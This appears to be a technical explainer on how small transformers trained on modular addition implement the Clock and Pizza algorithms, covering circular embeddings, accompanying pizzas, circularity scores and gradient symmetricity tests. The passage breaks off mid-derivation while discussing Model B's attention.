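# Telling Clock from Pizza Algorithms in Networks Trained on Modular Addition

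## Modular addition and the Clock and Pizza algorithms

Modular addition is addition that wraps around at a fixed whole number p, called the modulus. The sum of a and b modulo p is the remainder when a + b is divided by p, so it is always a whole number from 0 to p − 1. Hours on a clock work this way with p = 12: three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Small neural networks can learn modular addition from examples with perfect accuracy. Because the mathematics of the task is fully understood, it has become a standard exercise in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what computation a trained network performs by studying its weights and activations.

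*Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gave the first detailed account of a network trained on modular addition. The network placed the input numbers on circles and added their angles. Later that year, *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) named this procedure Clock and reported that very similar networks, trained on the same sums and just as accurate, used a different one, which it named Pizza. Two more recent papers argue that Clock and Pizza are not two different algorithms: *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) and *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025).

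### The network, part by part

Zhong and colleagues use p = 59 throughout. They trained on a random 80% of the 59 × 59 = 3,481 ordered pairs (a, b) and kept the other 20% for validation. Their network is a one-layer transformer, a much smaller version of the architecture behind language models. It takes two tokens, a and b, and gives its answer at the position of b. Nanda and colleagues had used p = 113 and a third token, an equals sign, where they read off the answer. When Zhong and colleagues added an equals sign to their networks' input, the results hardly changed.

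The network first looks up each input number in the embedding matrix, a table with one row of 128 learned numbers for each possible input. The row for a is its embedding, E_a. Because training starts from scratch, nothing in the table initially marks 8 as the neighbour of 9, and the network has to learn any arrangement of the rows. The network also adds a learned vector for each token's position, which distinguishes the first token from the second.

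Information passes between tokens only in the attention layer, which has four heads. At the position of b, each head multiplies the vectors of a and b by a learned matrix and outputs a weighted sum of the results. In an ordinary transformer, the head learns to compute the weights from the input vectors, so they vary with a and b, and the softmax function makes them positive and scales them to sum to 1. Constant attention instead fixes every weight at 1.

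The next component is a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with 512 hidden neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its 128 inputs, adds a constant, and applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(x, 0), which replaces negative values with zero. A second weight matrix converts the 512 outputs back into a vector of 128 numbers.

Finally, the unembedding matrix turns this vector into 59 logits. Each logit, written Q_abc, is the raw score for one candidate answer c, and the network predicts the c with the highest score. The logit for the right answer, c = a + b mod p, is called the correct logit.

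With constant attention the whole network fits into three lines. Write x_a and x_b for the two embeddings with their position vectors added, and W for the four heads' matrices added together:

y = x_b + W(x_a + x_b)

z = y + b_out + W_out ReLU(b_in + W_in y)

logits = W_U z

The lone x_b in the first line and the lone y in the second are skip connections, which carry a vector around a stage unchanged. Without them, the inputs enter only through their sum x_a + x_b, so a constant-attention transformer is nearly equivalent to a plain MLP applied to that sum. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) checked the skip connection around the MLP in 151 such networks and found that it usually accounted for less than 3% of the variance of the logits. The logits therefore depend mainly on the weighted sum of the neurons' outputs.

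### Models A and B

The two reference networks in the 2023 study differ only in the attention stage. Model A, which Zhong and colleagues labelled Pizza, has constant attention, while Model B, which they labelled Clock, has ordinary trainable attention. They trained every network for 20,000 passes, using the full training set at once, with the AdamW optimizer and fairly strong weight decay (a steady pull of all weights towards zero). They discarded runs whose final validation accuracy was below 100%.

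To move gradually between the two designs, they introduced the attention rate, α. The network uses αM + (1 − α)J, where M is a head's trainable attention matrix and J is the matrix of ones. Attention is constant at α = 0, as in Model A, and ordinary at α = 1, as in Model B.

The opening sentence of section 4 of *The Clock and the Pizza* swaps two labels, presenting Model A as the typical Clock and Model B as the typical Pizza. The rest of the paper, including the captions and measurements, correctly treats Model A as the Pizza and Model B as the Clock. Yip and colleagues reverse the attention rate in their background section, giving 0 for ordinary attention and 1 for constant attention. The papers also use different notation. Yip and colleagues write k for the angle that Zhong and colleagues call w_k, and the 2025 papers write n for the modulus and f for the frequency.

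### The Clock algorithm

Both algorithms begin by putting the numbers on a circle. Pick a whole number k between 1 and p − 1, the frequency, and let w_k = 2πk/p. The embedding of a is then the point

E_a = (cos(w_k a), sin(w_k a)).

With k = 1, the numbers 0 to p − 1 go once round the circle in their usual order. With k = 17 and p = 59, each step covers 17/59 of the circumference, and the full run from 0 to 58 goes round seventeen times. Since 59 is prime, no two numbers land on the same spot. A real embedding has 128 dimensions, enough for several such circles, each in its own plane.

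The Clock then adds the two angles. It does so with the textbook identities for the cosine and sine of a sum. Write u for the angle of the first input, w_k a, and v for the angle of the second, w_k b:

cos(u + v) = cos u cos v − sin u sin v

sin(u + v) = sin u cos v + cos u sin v

The result is a point on the same circle at angle u + v, the angle that represents a + b. Wrap-around needs no extra step, because angles that differ by a full turn give the same point.

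To read off the answer, the unembedding matrix stores a point (cos(w_k c), sin(w_k c)) for each candidate c and takes its dot product with the result:

Q_abc(Clock) = cos(w_k(a+b)) cos(w_k c) + sin(w_k(a+b)) sin(w_k c) = cos(w_k(a+b−c))

This is 1 when c is the right answer and less than 1 for every other c.

For 8 + 6 modulo 12 with k = 1, each hour is 30 degrees. 8 sits at 240 degrees, at the point (−0.50, −0.87), and 6 sits at 180 degrees, at (−1, 0). The cosine identity gives (−0.50)(−1) − (−0.87)(0) = 0.50, and the sine identity gives (−0.87)(−1) + (−0.50)(0) = 0.87. The point (0.50, 0.87) lies at 60 degrees, which is 2 o'clock. The logit for c = 2 is 1, the logits for 1 and 3 are both 0.87, and the logit for 8, opposite 2 on the clock face, is −1.

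Every step in the procedure is a weighted sum except multiplying a coordinate of E_a by a coordinate of E_b. Trainable attention can compute these products, since a head multiplies a weight that depends on one input by a vector that depends on the other. In the networks that Nanda and colleagues studied, the attention heads and the MLP computed the products together.

One circle is enough in principle, but the margin is small. With p = 59, the right answer scores 1 and the highest-scoring wrong answers score cos(2π/59), about 0.994, whichever k the circle has. Networks therefore use several circles and add up their logits. Every cosine equals 1 at the right answer, while at any wrong answer the cosines of different frequencies mostly differ and partly cancel. With k = 17, 3 and 44, the three main frequencies of Model A, the ideal Clock logit is 3 for the right answer and at most 1.94 for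 any other. Nanda and colleagues found that their main network used five frequencies, and a weighted sum of five cosines accounted for 95% of the variance of its logits. McCracken and colleagues prove more generally that if the number of randomly chosen frequencies grows like the logarithm of the modulus, the right answer's margin grows along with it.

### The Pizza algorithm

A network with constant attention has no ready way to multiply its inputs, because all it gets is their sum. The Pizza works from that. It starts with the same circular embedding and then takes the midpoint of the two points,

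E_ab = (E_a + E_b)/2.

(Sum and midpoint differ by a factor of 2, which later weights absorb.) The rules for adding two cosines or two sines turn this into

E_ab = cos(w_k(a−b)/2) · (cos(w_k(a+b)/2), sin(w_k(a+b)/2)).

The bracket on the right is a point on the circle at half the angle of a + b. The factor in front of it depends only on the difference between the inputs. Its absolute value is the midpoint's distance from the centre, and when it is negative, the midpoint lies on the opposite side of the centre from that point.

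Halving the angle creates a difficulty, because pairs with the same sum can have midpoints on opposite sides of the centre. On a clock face, seven pairs add up to 2 modulo 12. The midpoint of 1 and 1 is at 1 o'clock on the rim. The midpoint of 0 and 2 lies in the same direction but a little further in, that of 11 and 3 is halfway to the centre, and that of 10 and 4 is at the centre. The midpoints of 9 and 5, 8 and 6, and 7 and 7 continue out the other side, reaching the rim at 7 o'clock. The midpoints for each answer therefore lie on a straight line through the centre. The lines for all the answers cut the disc into 2p narrow slices, in opposite pairs, which gives the Pizza algorithm its name. To add, a network has to find which pair of opposite slices contains the midpoint, since either slice in a pair gives the same answer.

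Absolute values do exactly this, as they throw away the sign. One could take the dot product of the midpoint with a unit vector along the line for c, drop the sign, and use the result as the logit. Zhong and colleagues mention this possibility but say that it is uncommon in trained networks. What they describe instead is a step that doubles the angle. It rests on the approximation

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t.

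Both sides equal 1 at t = 0, 0 at 45 degrees and −1 at 90 degrees, and both repeat every 180 degrees. In between, the left side is a bit closer to zero, because cos 2t = (|cos t| − |sin t|)(|cos t| + |sin t|) and the second factor lies between 1 and 1.41. The gap is widest, at about 0.17, near t = 20 degrees and at the corresponding points in the rest of the cycle.

Let x and y be the coordinates of the midpoint. Then two differences of absolute values are enough:

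H_x = |x| − |y| ≈ |cos(w_k(a−b)/2)| cos(w_k(a+b))

H_y = |x + y|/√2 − |x − y|/√2 ≈ |cos(w_k(a−b)/2)| sin(w_k(a+b))

The first line follows from substituting t = w_k(a+b)/2 into the approximation. The second follows from the same calculation with the axes rotated by 45 degrees. Both lines contain the full angle w_k(a+b) instead of the half-angle, and it no longer matters which side of the centre the midpoint was on.

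Two ReLU neurons with opposite input weights can compute an absolute value, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so eight neurons could handle a circle. Equivalently, ReLU(x) = (x + |x|)/2, so each neuron computes a linear term plus an absolute value term, and the linear terms cancel when the neurons balance one another.

The read-out is the same as in the Clock, a dot product with (cos(w_k c), sin(w_k c)):

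Q_abc(Pizza) = H_x cos(w_k c) + H_y sin(w_k c) ≈ |cos(w_k(a−b)/2)| cos(w_k(a+b−c))

This is the Clock's logit multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart a and b are.

For 8 + 6 modulo 12, the midpoint of (−0.50, −0.87) and (−1, 0) is (−0.75, −0.43). It lies at 210 degrees, in the direction of 7 o'clock, at a distance of 0.87 from the centre. The formula gives the same distance, |cos(30°)|, because the inputs are two hours apart. Then H_x = 0.75 − 0.43 = 0.32 and H_y = (1.18 − 0.32)/1.41 = 0.61. The logit for c = 2 is 0.32 × 0.50 + 0.61 × 0.87 = 0.69. The logit is 0.61 for c = 3 and 0.58 for c = 1, so 2 again has the highest logit. Without the approximation error, the logits would have been 0.87 for c = 2 and 0.75 for both c = 1 and c = 3.

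The error matters more when the answers are closer together on the circle. It tilts the vector (H_x, H_y) away from its true direction by up to about 3 degrees, which does no harm when neighbouring answers are 30 degrees apart. At p = 59 they are 6.1 degrees apart, and the eight-neuron version with a single circle would in a few cases score a neighbour of the right answer highest. Trained networks use more neurons. Zhong and colleagues analysed a network without attention, in which linear layers and ReLUs process the sum of the embeddings, and found 44 neurons serving one of its circles. As the midpoint's angle t goes round, the weighted sum of these neurons closely follows 8 cos(2t + 2), which is the doubled angle again with a harmless shift.

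The factor |cos(w_k(a−b)/2)| remains however the neurons divide the computation. Zhong and colleagues prove that any combination of cos x, sin x, cos y and sin y that is symmetric in x and y equals cos((x−y)/2) times a function of x + y. Anything a network computes from the plain sum of two points on a circle therefore starts with this factor. For that reason, they define the Pizza by the pattern in its output and leave the exact circuit open.

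### Inputs on opposite sides of the circle

The factor is also the Pizza algorithm's weakness. On the clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, as are 2 and 8, so both pairs have their midpoint at the centre. But 1 + 7 is 8 and 2 + 8 is 10, and a later stage that receives only the midpoint cannot distinguish the two sums. All six pairs of opposite numbers share this midpoint, and they have six different answers. The Clock algorithm handles all six because it adds the angles. For 1 + 7, it adds 30 degrees and 210 degrees to get 240 degrees, which is 8 o'clock.

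With an odd modulus, no two numbers are exactly opposite. At p = 59 the factor never falls below 0.027, and an exact calculation would still find the right answer in a vector of that length. But a trained network's circles are slightly out of shape, its angle doubling is approximate, and the other circles contribute to every logit, so a signal at 3% of full strength easily gets lost. Zhong and colleagues tested this on Model A by keeping one circle of the embedding matrix and deleting the rest, a procedure they call circle isolation. Accuracy fell to 32.8% over all pairs and to zero at certain values of a − b.

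Using several frequencies lets the network handle pairs of numbers that are opposite on one circle. These pairs are usually not opposite on another circle, because a different k arranges the numbers in a different order. For any pair with a − b = 26, such as 30 and 4, the angle on the circle with k = 17 is 17 × 26 = 442 steps of 1/59 of a turn. Removing seven full turns leaves 29 steps, which is as close to half a turn as 59 allows. The factor is therefore only 0.03 on this circle, but it is 0.53 for k = 3 and 0.34 for k = 44. If the three circles count equally, the ideal Pizza logit is 0.90 for the right answer and 0.82 for the best wrong answer.

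The correct sum therefore leads by only 0.07. When a = b, all three factors are 1 and the lead is 1.06, which is the Clock's lead for every pair. Extra circles increase the Clock's lead equally for all sums. In a Pizza network, they also have to compensate for one another where their factors are small, and the lead remains much smaller for some differences a − b than for others. It is a little unclear how well three circles do in practice, because Zhong and colleagues give the accuracy of Model A with its three main circles as 91.4% in the body of the paper and as 99.7% in a footnote and an appendix.

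### Accompanying pizzas

Model A reaches 100% accuracy when three more circles are included. Each is paired with one of the main circles and has exactly twice its frequency. Zhong and colleagues call these additional circles "accompanying pizzas."

Doubling the frequency doubles every angle. Two numbers half a turn apart on the main circle are then a full turn apart on the accompanying one, in other words at the same place, and their midpoint is out on the rim instead of at the centre. The midpoint on the accompanying circle is

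cos(w_k(a−b)) · (cos(w_k(a+b)), sin(w_k(a+b))).

Its angle is already the full angle of a + b, with w_k still standing for the main circle's angle. No absolute values are needed, and the network can read the point off directly with the main circle's output vectors. It does so with a minus sign:

A_c = −cos(w_k(a−b)) cos(w_k(a+b−c))

For numbers opposite each other on the main circle, w_k(a−b) is close to half a turn, −cos(w_k(a−b)) is close to 1, and the term adds nearly its full strength to the right answer. For a = b it is −1 and the term works against the right answer, but there the main circle is at its strongest and can afford it. If f stands for the Pizza factor, the accompanying factor is 1 − 2f², so the extra term helps wherever f is below 0.71. These are the two factors for the pair with a − b = 26:

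| Frequency k of the main circle | Steps apart, out of 59 | Pizza factor | Factor of the accompanying pizza |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 29 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 19 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| 44 | 23 | 0.34 | 0.77 |

By the end of training, this repair contributes little to Model A's accuracy. The three accompanying circles reach only 16.7% accuracy by themselves, and removing them after training lowers the network's accuracy by 0.3 percentage points. Accompanying circles matter more earlier in training. In a constant-attention network, removing one after 600 of the 20,000 training passes lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 97.9%. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that these circles form early to compensate for the weak spots, and that weight decay then shrinks them once the main circles work well enough without them.

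Yip and colleagues found the same mechanism inside the MLP of their own constant-attention networks, where its effect was substantial. Each hidden neuron responds mainly to one frequency, and in about 84% of neurons the next strongest frequency is exactly double the main one. They calculated what this second component adds to the logits and got the formula above, up to a constant. They became interested in it because the Clock formula fit the logits of their main network, supposedly a Pizza, better than the Pizza formula did, explaining 98% of the variance compared with 86%. When they kept only the part of the logits that passes through the absolute values, the Pizza formula fit better, explaining 99% compared with 85%.

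Adding the accompanying term to a single circle at half strength makes the total factor f + ½ − f², which stays between 0.5 and 0.75 for every pair of inputs, whereas f alone ranges from almost 0 to 1. This removes most of the dependence on a − b, so a network can rely mainly on the Pizza method and still have logits that look rather like a Clock's.

### Why accuracy cannot separate them

For a single circle, the Pizza factor does not depend on c, so it multiplies all 59 logits by the same positive number and leaves their order unchanged. The two ideal formulas therefore pick the same answer for all 3,481 pairs. With several circles, the factor changes how much each circle contributes, and in the example above it shrinks the right answer's lead to 0.07, but accuracy depends only on which logit is highest. Zhong and colleagues also kept only runs with 100% validation accuracy, so Model A and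 Model B agree on every sum they had not seen in training.

Tests that distinguish such networks must examine more than their answers. Some use the weights. The circularity score measures how closely the main directions of the embedding matrix follow cosine waves. Both algorithms need circles, so the score is used to exclude networks that neither label fits. The MLP weights show the phase of the cosines each hidden neuron receives and the phase of those it sends to the logits. Other evidence comes from the attention weights a network computes for different inputs and from the attention rate set before training.

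Gradient symmetricity compares how a logit responds to small changes in E_a and in E_b. The responses should be the same in the Pizza algorithm but different in the Clock, because the Clock uses products. Distance irrelevance measures how much the correct logit varies when a − b stays fixed. Circle isolation involves editing the embedding matrix and then examining the logits that the edited network produces.

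## Checking the embedding matrix for circles

Clock and Pizza both begin by placing the input numbers on circles, so the first thing to check in a trained network is whether its embedding matrix contains any. Reading the matrix directly is not enough. For p = 59 it has 59 rows of 128 numbers, and training doesn't necessarily put the cosine in one column and the sine in the next. McCracken and colleagues found entries larger than 2 in some of their matrices, although a plain cosine or sine never exceeds 1. They suggest that a column contains a cosine wave that training has stretched and shifted. The circles then lie at an angle to the columns, so finding them requires a change of coordinates, using either a Fourier transform or principal component analysis.

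### Listing the frequencies

A discrete Fourier transform splits each column into cosine and sine waves that complete a whole number of cycles over the numbers 0 to p − 1. For each frequency k, it produces two vectors of 128 numbers:

C_k = (2/p) Σ_a cos(w_k a) E_a

S_k = (2/p) Σ_a sin(w_k a) E_a

The frequency-k part of the embedding is cos(w_k a) C_k + sin(w_k a) S_k. If C_k and S_k are perpendicular and equally long, this point moves around a circle as a increases. Otherwise it moves around an ellipse, which flattens into a line segment when C_k and S_k are parallel or one of them is zero.

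Any table with 59 rows, even a random one, splits exactly into 29 such ellipses and a constant, so their presence alone is not evidence of learned structure. The evidence is a few large ellipses, with the rest close to zero. The size of frequency k is √(|C_k|² + |S_k|²). Nanda and colleagues found that only 6 of the 56 possible frequencies had a non-negligible size in their main network, which used p = 113.

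The list stops at half the modulus because k and p − k give the same waves. For example, going round 44 times in one direction visits the same points as going round 15 times in the other. Model A's three main frequencies, 17, 3 and 44, appear in a Fourier list as 17, 3 and 15, and their accompanying pizzas, at twice the frequency, appear as 25, 6 and 29. A frequency listed along with its double is a hint of a Pizza, though when a model uses several of the 29 possible frequencies, one can also be double another by chance.

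Papers use different thresholds for how large a frequency must be to count. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, counts a frequency if its size is more than five times the median. Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, treat the cosine and sine parts separately and count those more than half the size of the largest. A circle a third the size of the largest and ten times the median would count under Nguyen's rule but not under Furuta's.

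A frequency can also be present in the embedding matrix but be little used by the rest of the network. Nanda and colleagues found six frequencies there, but later parts of the network made significant use of only five. They confirmed this by deleting those five, which reduced performance to chance, while deleting the other 95% of frequencies improved it slightly. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) adds a useful control at p = 31. It keeps or removes the few frequencies with the most power in the first-layer weights, then compares the resulting accuracy with that for randomly drawn frequencies, averaged over 20 draws per network.

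### The circularity score

Zhong and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the direction in the 128-dimensional space along which the 59 embeddings vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. Each component gives one value for every input number. Plotting the first component against the second usually showed a circle in Models A and B, and plotting later pairs of components usually did too. You can read a circle's frequency off the plot by counting the places around it from 0 to 1. Model A's first circle has a frequency of 17.

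To sort many networks without looking at plots, they defined circularity. If v_{l,j} is the value of the l-th principal component for the number j, then

circularity = ¼ Σ_{l=1..4} max_k [ 2 |Σ_j v_{l,j} e^{2πi jk/p}|² / (p Σ_j v_{l,j}²) ]

The expression in square brackets is the share of a component's total power at frequency k, with a factor of 2 because k and p − k each carry half of that power. The formula finds the k with the largest share for each of the first four components and averages the four shares. A pure cosine wave scores 1, and a component split equally between two frequencies scores 0.5.

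Zhong and colleagues call a network circular if it scores at least 99.5%. This threshold is strict. A network with three perfect components scores exactly 99.5% if the fourth has 2% of its power at other frequencies. Models A and B both score around 99.8%, so the score does not distinguish them. It is useful only for excluding networks that neither label fits.

The score uses only four components, enough for two circles, whereas Model A has three main circles and three accompanying ones. It is also computed for each component separately, regardless of whether any two share a frequency, so four pure cosines at four different frequencies would score a perfect 1 even though no two of them form a circle.

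### How many networks pass

Most networks fail the circularity test. Of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained, with attention rates from 0 to 1 and a range of widths, 34.31% were circular. The share was 9.95% with two layers, 11.55% with three and 6.08% with four. The non-circular networks in their plots had still learned addition, since the plots include only runs with 100% validation accuracy. Their main results on when networks become Clocks or Pizzas cover only circular networks, which are about a third of the one-layer networks and about a tenth of the deeper ones. The plots became noisier when they included the other one-layer networks.

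Circularity also depends on the architecture. Zhong and colleagues trained some networks without attention, and those that added the two embeddings had higher circularity with two hidden layers than with one. Those that concatenated the embeddings were more often non-circular.

Zhong and colleagues did not apply the filter to two of their variants, where the score has no clear meaning. One variant has separate embeddings for the two input positions, which makes 118 rows, and the other has an extra row for an equals sign. A Fourier transform still works for both if it covers one set of 59 number rows at a time.

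### Lines and Lissajous curves

Zhong and colleagues showed two examples of non-circular embeddings and left their analysis for later. In one, the first principal component looks like a straight line when plotted against the input numbers in a rearranged order. In the other, the first three components trace a looping three-dimensional curve similar to a Lissajous curve, which is the path of a point whose horizontal and vertical positions follow waves of different frequencies. If the vertical frequency is twice the horizontal one, for example, the path can be a figure of eight.

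In 2025, McCracken and colleagues offered the explanation that the components in the plot belong to different circles. They took a network with modulus 91 and computed the Fourier transform of each principal component separately. Components 1 and 2 had frequency 35, components 3 and 4 had frequency 8, and components 5 and 6 had frequency 25. Each pair formed a circle. Plotting component 1 against component 3, or component 4 against component 5, gave a Lissajous curve.

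(The caption of their last circle names components 4 and 5 with frequency 25, but another caption gives component 4 frequency 8, so the circle must be components 5 and 6. The circle for frequency 35 has only 13 distinct points, with seven numbers on each, because 35 and 91 share the factor 7. This cannot happen at a prime modulus such as 59.)

This explains the looping curve well. Three components can hold one whole circle and half of another, so a plot of the first three must mix frequencies even if the embedding consists of perfect circles. But the evidence is too thin to support the paper's claim to have answered all the open problems about non-circular embeddings, because the plots come from one random seed, at a different modulus, in a network without attention. The straight line also needs another explanation, since it involves only one component, so there is no second one to mismatch.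 If the rearranged order counts in steps of a fixed size, an exact straight line over 59 numbers has 61% of its power at one frequency and the rest at multiples of that frequency.

Mismatched pairs cannot lower the circularity score, because the score is computed separately for each component. If a network fails the filter, at least one of its first four components must itself contain several frequencies.

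### Grouping by frequency instead of rank

Principal component analysis can produce such mixed components even when the embedding contains clean circles, because it orders directions by how much the embeddings vary along them, regardless of frequency. Suppose an embedding consists of two circles of equal size in perpendicular planes. Every direction in the four-dimensional space they span then has the same variance, so the analysis may return any four perpendicular directions in that space, including ones that mix the two circles equally.

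The check can fail even when the two circles' variances are not exactly equal. If one circle has 5% less variance than the other, and each of its axes has a cosine similarity of only 0.01 with an axis of the other circle, then 3.4% of each principal component's power is at the wrong frequency. Circularity is then 96.6%, far below the cut-off, although both circles are intact. Two random directions in 128 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.09, so a network's circles must be very nearly perpendicular, or clearly different in size, to pass.

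A practical way to check for circles is to group by frequency first and look at shapes second. The Fourier transform shows which frequencies are large, and for each one we compare the lengths of C_k and S_k and measure the angle between them. This finds the circle for frequency 8 whether it occupies components 3 and 4, components 2 and 5, or parts of six different components. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also group hidden neurons by frequency first, and apply principal component analysis only within each group.

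So a circularity score above 99.5% is good evidence of single-frequency waves, while a lower score is ambiguous. Some of the discarded networks probably have ordinary circles that the principal components blend together, and others may have something different, such as the straight line. McCracken and colleagues do not give the proportions. They found that single cosines fit nearly all first-layer neurons in one-layer networks, which suggests that the first group is large, since those neurons get their cosines from the embeddings. But they trained their networks with other settings, so the 2023 networks would still need a recount.

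### Choosing the right order for the rows

The result of a Fourier transform also depends on the order of the rows. The ordinary order 0, 1, 2 and so on suits modular addition, because adding 1 moves every number one step along, but it does not suit modular multiplication. Furuta and colleagues trained transformers to multiply modulo 97 and found that the embedding matrix used all frequencies about equally, which made multiplication look very different from addition.

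Nguyen trained a one-layer transformer to multiply modulo 113 and got the same flat spectrum at first. He then sorted the rows by discrete logarithm, the exponent that a fixed number needs to produce the input. Modulo 7, for instance, the successive powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, so the logarithm of 2 is 2 and that of 6 is 3. Adding the logarithms of 2 and 6 gives 5, and the fifth power of 3 is 5, which equals 2 × 6 modulo 7. Multiplication modulo 7 thus becomes addition modulo 6, and multiplication modulo a prime p becomes addition modulo p − 1. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) makes the same point about p = 113. The row for 0 has to be left out because no power of the fixed number is 0.

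After this reordering, Nguyen applied exactly the same Fourier transform to the same weights:

| Measure of the embedding matrix | Ordinary order | Order by discrete logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient (0 = all frequencies equal, near 1 = one dominates) | 0.071 | 0.579 |
| Frequencies above five times the median | 0 | 4 |

The four frequencies were 2, 8, 47 and 56. Nguyen found 4 to 7 key frequencies at each of ten primes from 59 to 113. At p = 113 the pattern appeared in about 80% of random seeds, so the right order does not make every network sparse. An experiment by Furuta and colleagues fits this account. Frozen inner layers from an addition network helped a new network learn multiplication, but a frozen embedding matrix hindered it. We would expect this if networks use the same computation for both tasks but arrange the numbers on the circles differently.

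A mismatch of this kind is unlikely to explain the low circularity scores for addition, since the score already uses the order that suits the task. But even in the right order, a network made of clean waves can have a flat spectrum. McCracken and colleagues found that networks with one hidden layer and no embedding matrix, in which each input number has its own input line, learn nearly every possible frequency. Adding a trainable embedding matrix or more layers sharply reduces the number of frequencies. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes a network whose 512 neurons together cover all 11 available frequencies, while each neuron uses only one. A transform summed over all its neurons would look dense, and the structure is visible only in individual neurons.

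## Testing whether the gradients treat both inputs alike

A network whose embeddings form circles may multiply the two embeddings' coordinates, like the Clock, or add the embeddings, like the Pizza. We can distinguish these operations by making small changes to the inputs. In a sum x + y, a small increase in x has the same effect as an equal increase in y. In a product xy, the effect of increasing x is proportional to y, and the effect of increasing y is proportional to x, so the two effects usually differ. Zhong and colleagues based a test on this difference and called its result gradient symmetricity.

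### How to compute the score

The gradient of the logit Q_abc with respect to E_a is a vector of 128 slopes, one for each coordinate of E_a. Each slope gives the rate at which the logit changes as that coordinate increases. The gradient with respect to E_b is another vector of 128 slopes. Cosine similarity compares their directions:

sim(u, v) = u · v / (|u| |v|)

It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Gradient symmetricity is the average over a set S of triples (a, b, c):

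gradient symmetricity = (1/|S|) Σ_{(a,b,c) in S} sim(∂Q_abc/∂E_a, ∂Q_abc/∂E_b)

For each triple, we run the network on the two embeddings, differentiate the logit for c with respect to each embedding, and compute the cosine similarity of the two gradients. We then average over triples. Zhong and colleagues used 100 random triples, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues later used all 59³. The candidate c need not be the correct answer, and in a random triple it is correct only one time in 59.

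The two embeddings have to be separate variables in the code. Differentiating with respect to the rows of the embedding matrix goes wrong when a = b, because both inputs then use the same row and the software returns one combined gradient.

The score does not depend on the lengths of the gradients. A network whose gradient for a was twice as long as its gradient for b, but pointed in the same direction, would still score 1.

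### Why adding the embeddings gives a score of 1

Suppose a network uses its inputs only through the sum E_a + E_b. Each logit is then some function F_c of that sum, and by the chain rule

∂Q_abc/∂E_a = ∂Q_abc/∂E_b = ∇F_c(E_a + E_b).

The two gradients are the same vector, so their similarity is exactly 1 for every triple, whatever F_c is. The ideal Pizza scores 1 because it uses only the midpoint. For 8 + 6 modulo 12 with c = 2, the eight-neuron Pizza has the gradient (−0.25, −0.36) with respect to both embeddings.

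### Why the ideal Clock scores 0

Take a Clock with one circle and call the coordinates of the embeddings (x_a, y_a) and (x_b, y_b). Its logit is

Q_abc = (x_a x_b − y_a y_b) cos(w_k c) + (x_a y_b + y_a x_b) sin(w_k c).

Differentiating with respect to x_a and y_a leaves only the coordinates of b:

∂Q_abc/∂E_a = (x_b cos(w_k c) + y_b sin(w_k c), x_b sin(w_k c) − y_b cos(w_k c))

Putting in x_b = cos(w_k b) and y_b = sin(w_k b) turns this into

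∂Q_abc/∂E_a = (cos(w_k(c−b)), sin(w_k(c−b))).

The same steps for the other input give

∂Q_abc/∂E_b = (cos(w_k(c−a)), sin(w_k(c−a))).

Both gradients are unit vectors, one at angle w_k(c−b) and the other at angle w_k(c−a). The angle between them is w_k(a−b), so their similarity is cos(w_k(a−b)), which does not depend on the candidate c.

For 8 + 6 modulo 12, the inputs are two hours, or 60 degrees, apart, so the similarity is 0.5. For 1 + 7, the inputs are on opposite sides of the clock face, so the similarity is −1. Among the twelve ordered pairs that add up to 2, the similarity is 1 for two pairs, 0.5 for four, −0.5 for four and −1 for two, which averages to 0. The average is also 0 at any other modulus, because the cosine sums to zero over a full set of differences.

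When there are several circles in perpendicular planes, the similarity is a weighted average of the cosines for each frequency, and the weights depend on how strongly the logit responds to each circle. Each cosine averages to 0, so an ideal Clock scores 0 however many circles it has.

The score's name is a little misleading, because the Clock does treat its inputs alike in an everyday sense. Swapping E_a and E_b leaves the logit unchanged, and each gradient makes the same angle, w_k(c−a−b), with its own embedding. The gradients differ because the embeddings point in different directions, so even a perfect Clock has identical gradients when a = b.

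### The 2023 measurements

Zhong and colleagues first compared the gradients in plots. They projected both gradients onto the six largest principal components of the embedding matrix, which in Model A hold its three main circles. Each plot shows one triple, with one point per component. A point's horizontal position is the slope along that component for the first input, and its vertical position is the slope for the second, so equal gradients put every point on the diagonal. Model A's points were on the diagonal, and Model B's were generally off it.

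The scores agree with the plots. Model A has a gradient symmetricity of 99.37% and Model B has 33.36%.

Model A does not reach exactly 100% because of a skip connection. Its hidden neurons receive y = x_b + W(x_a + x_b), so b enters once through the sum and once more by itself. If g is the gradient of the logit with respect to y, then

∂Q_abc/∂E_a = Wᵀg and ∂Q_abc/∂E_b = Wᵀg + g.

The extra g turns the second gradient slightly away from the first. If g were at right angles to Wᵀg, a similarity of 0.9937 would mean that g was about 11% as long as Wᵀg. This fits with the skip connection having little influence. The position vectors cause no asymmetry because they are constants and both gradients are taken at the same point.

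### Why Model B is well above 0

Model B's score is much closer to 0, the ideal Clock's score, than to 1, the Pizza's, but it is too far from 0 for sampling error to explain. For a Clock with one circle, the similarities have a standard deviation of 0.71, so an average over 100 random triples would typically be within 0.07 of zero, or within about 0.04 with three equally strong circles.

One possible explanation is that Model B is a hybrid. Zhong and colleagues suggest that some networks between the two types use some principal components in the Clock way and others in the Pizza way. A network with two Clock circles and one Pizza circle, all with equally long gradients, would score 33%, almost exactly Model B's value. But their circle isolation results count against this explanation, because accuracy did not depend on a − b when they kept one of Model B's circles at a time, whereas it would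 have for a Pizza circle.

It is more likely that addition and multiplication are mixed within each circle. In ordinary attention, a head at the position of b gives a weight A to the vector of a and 1 − A to the vector of b. If V stands for the head's combined matrix, its output is

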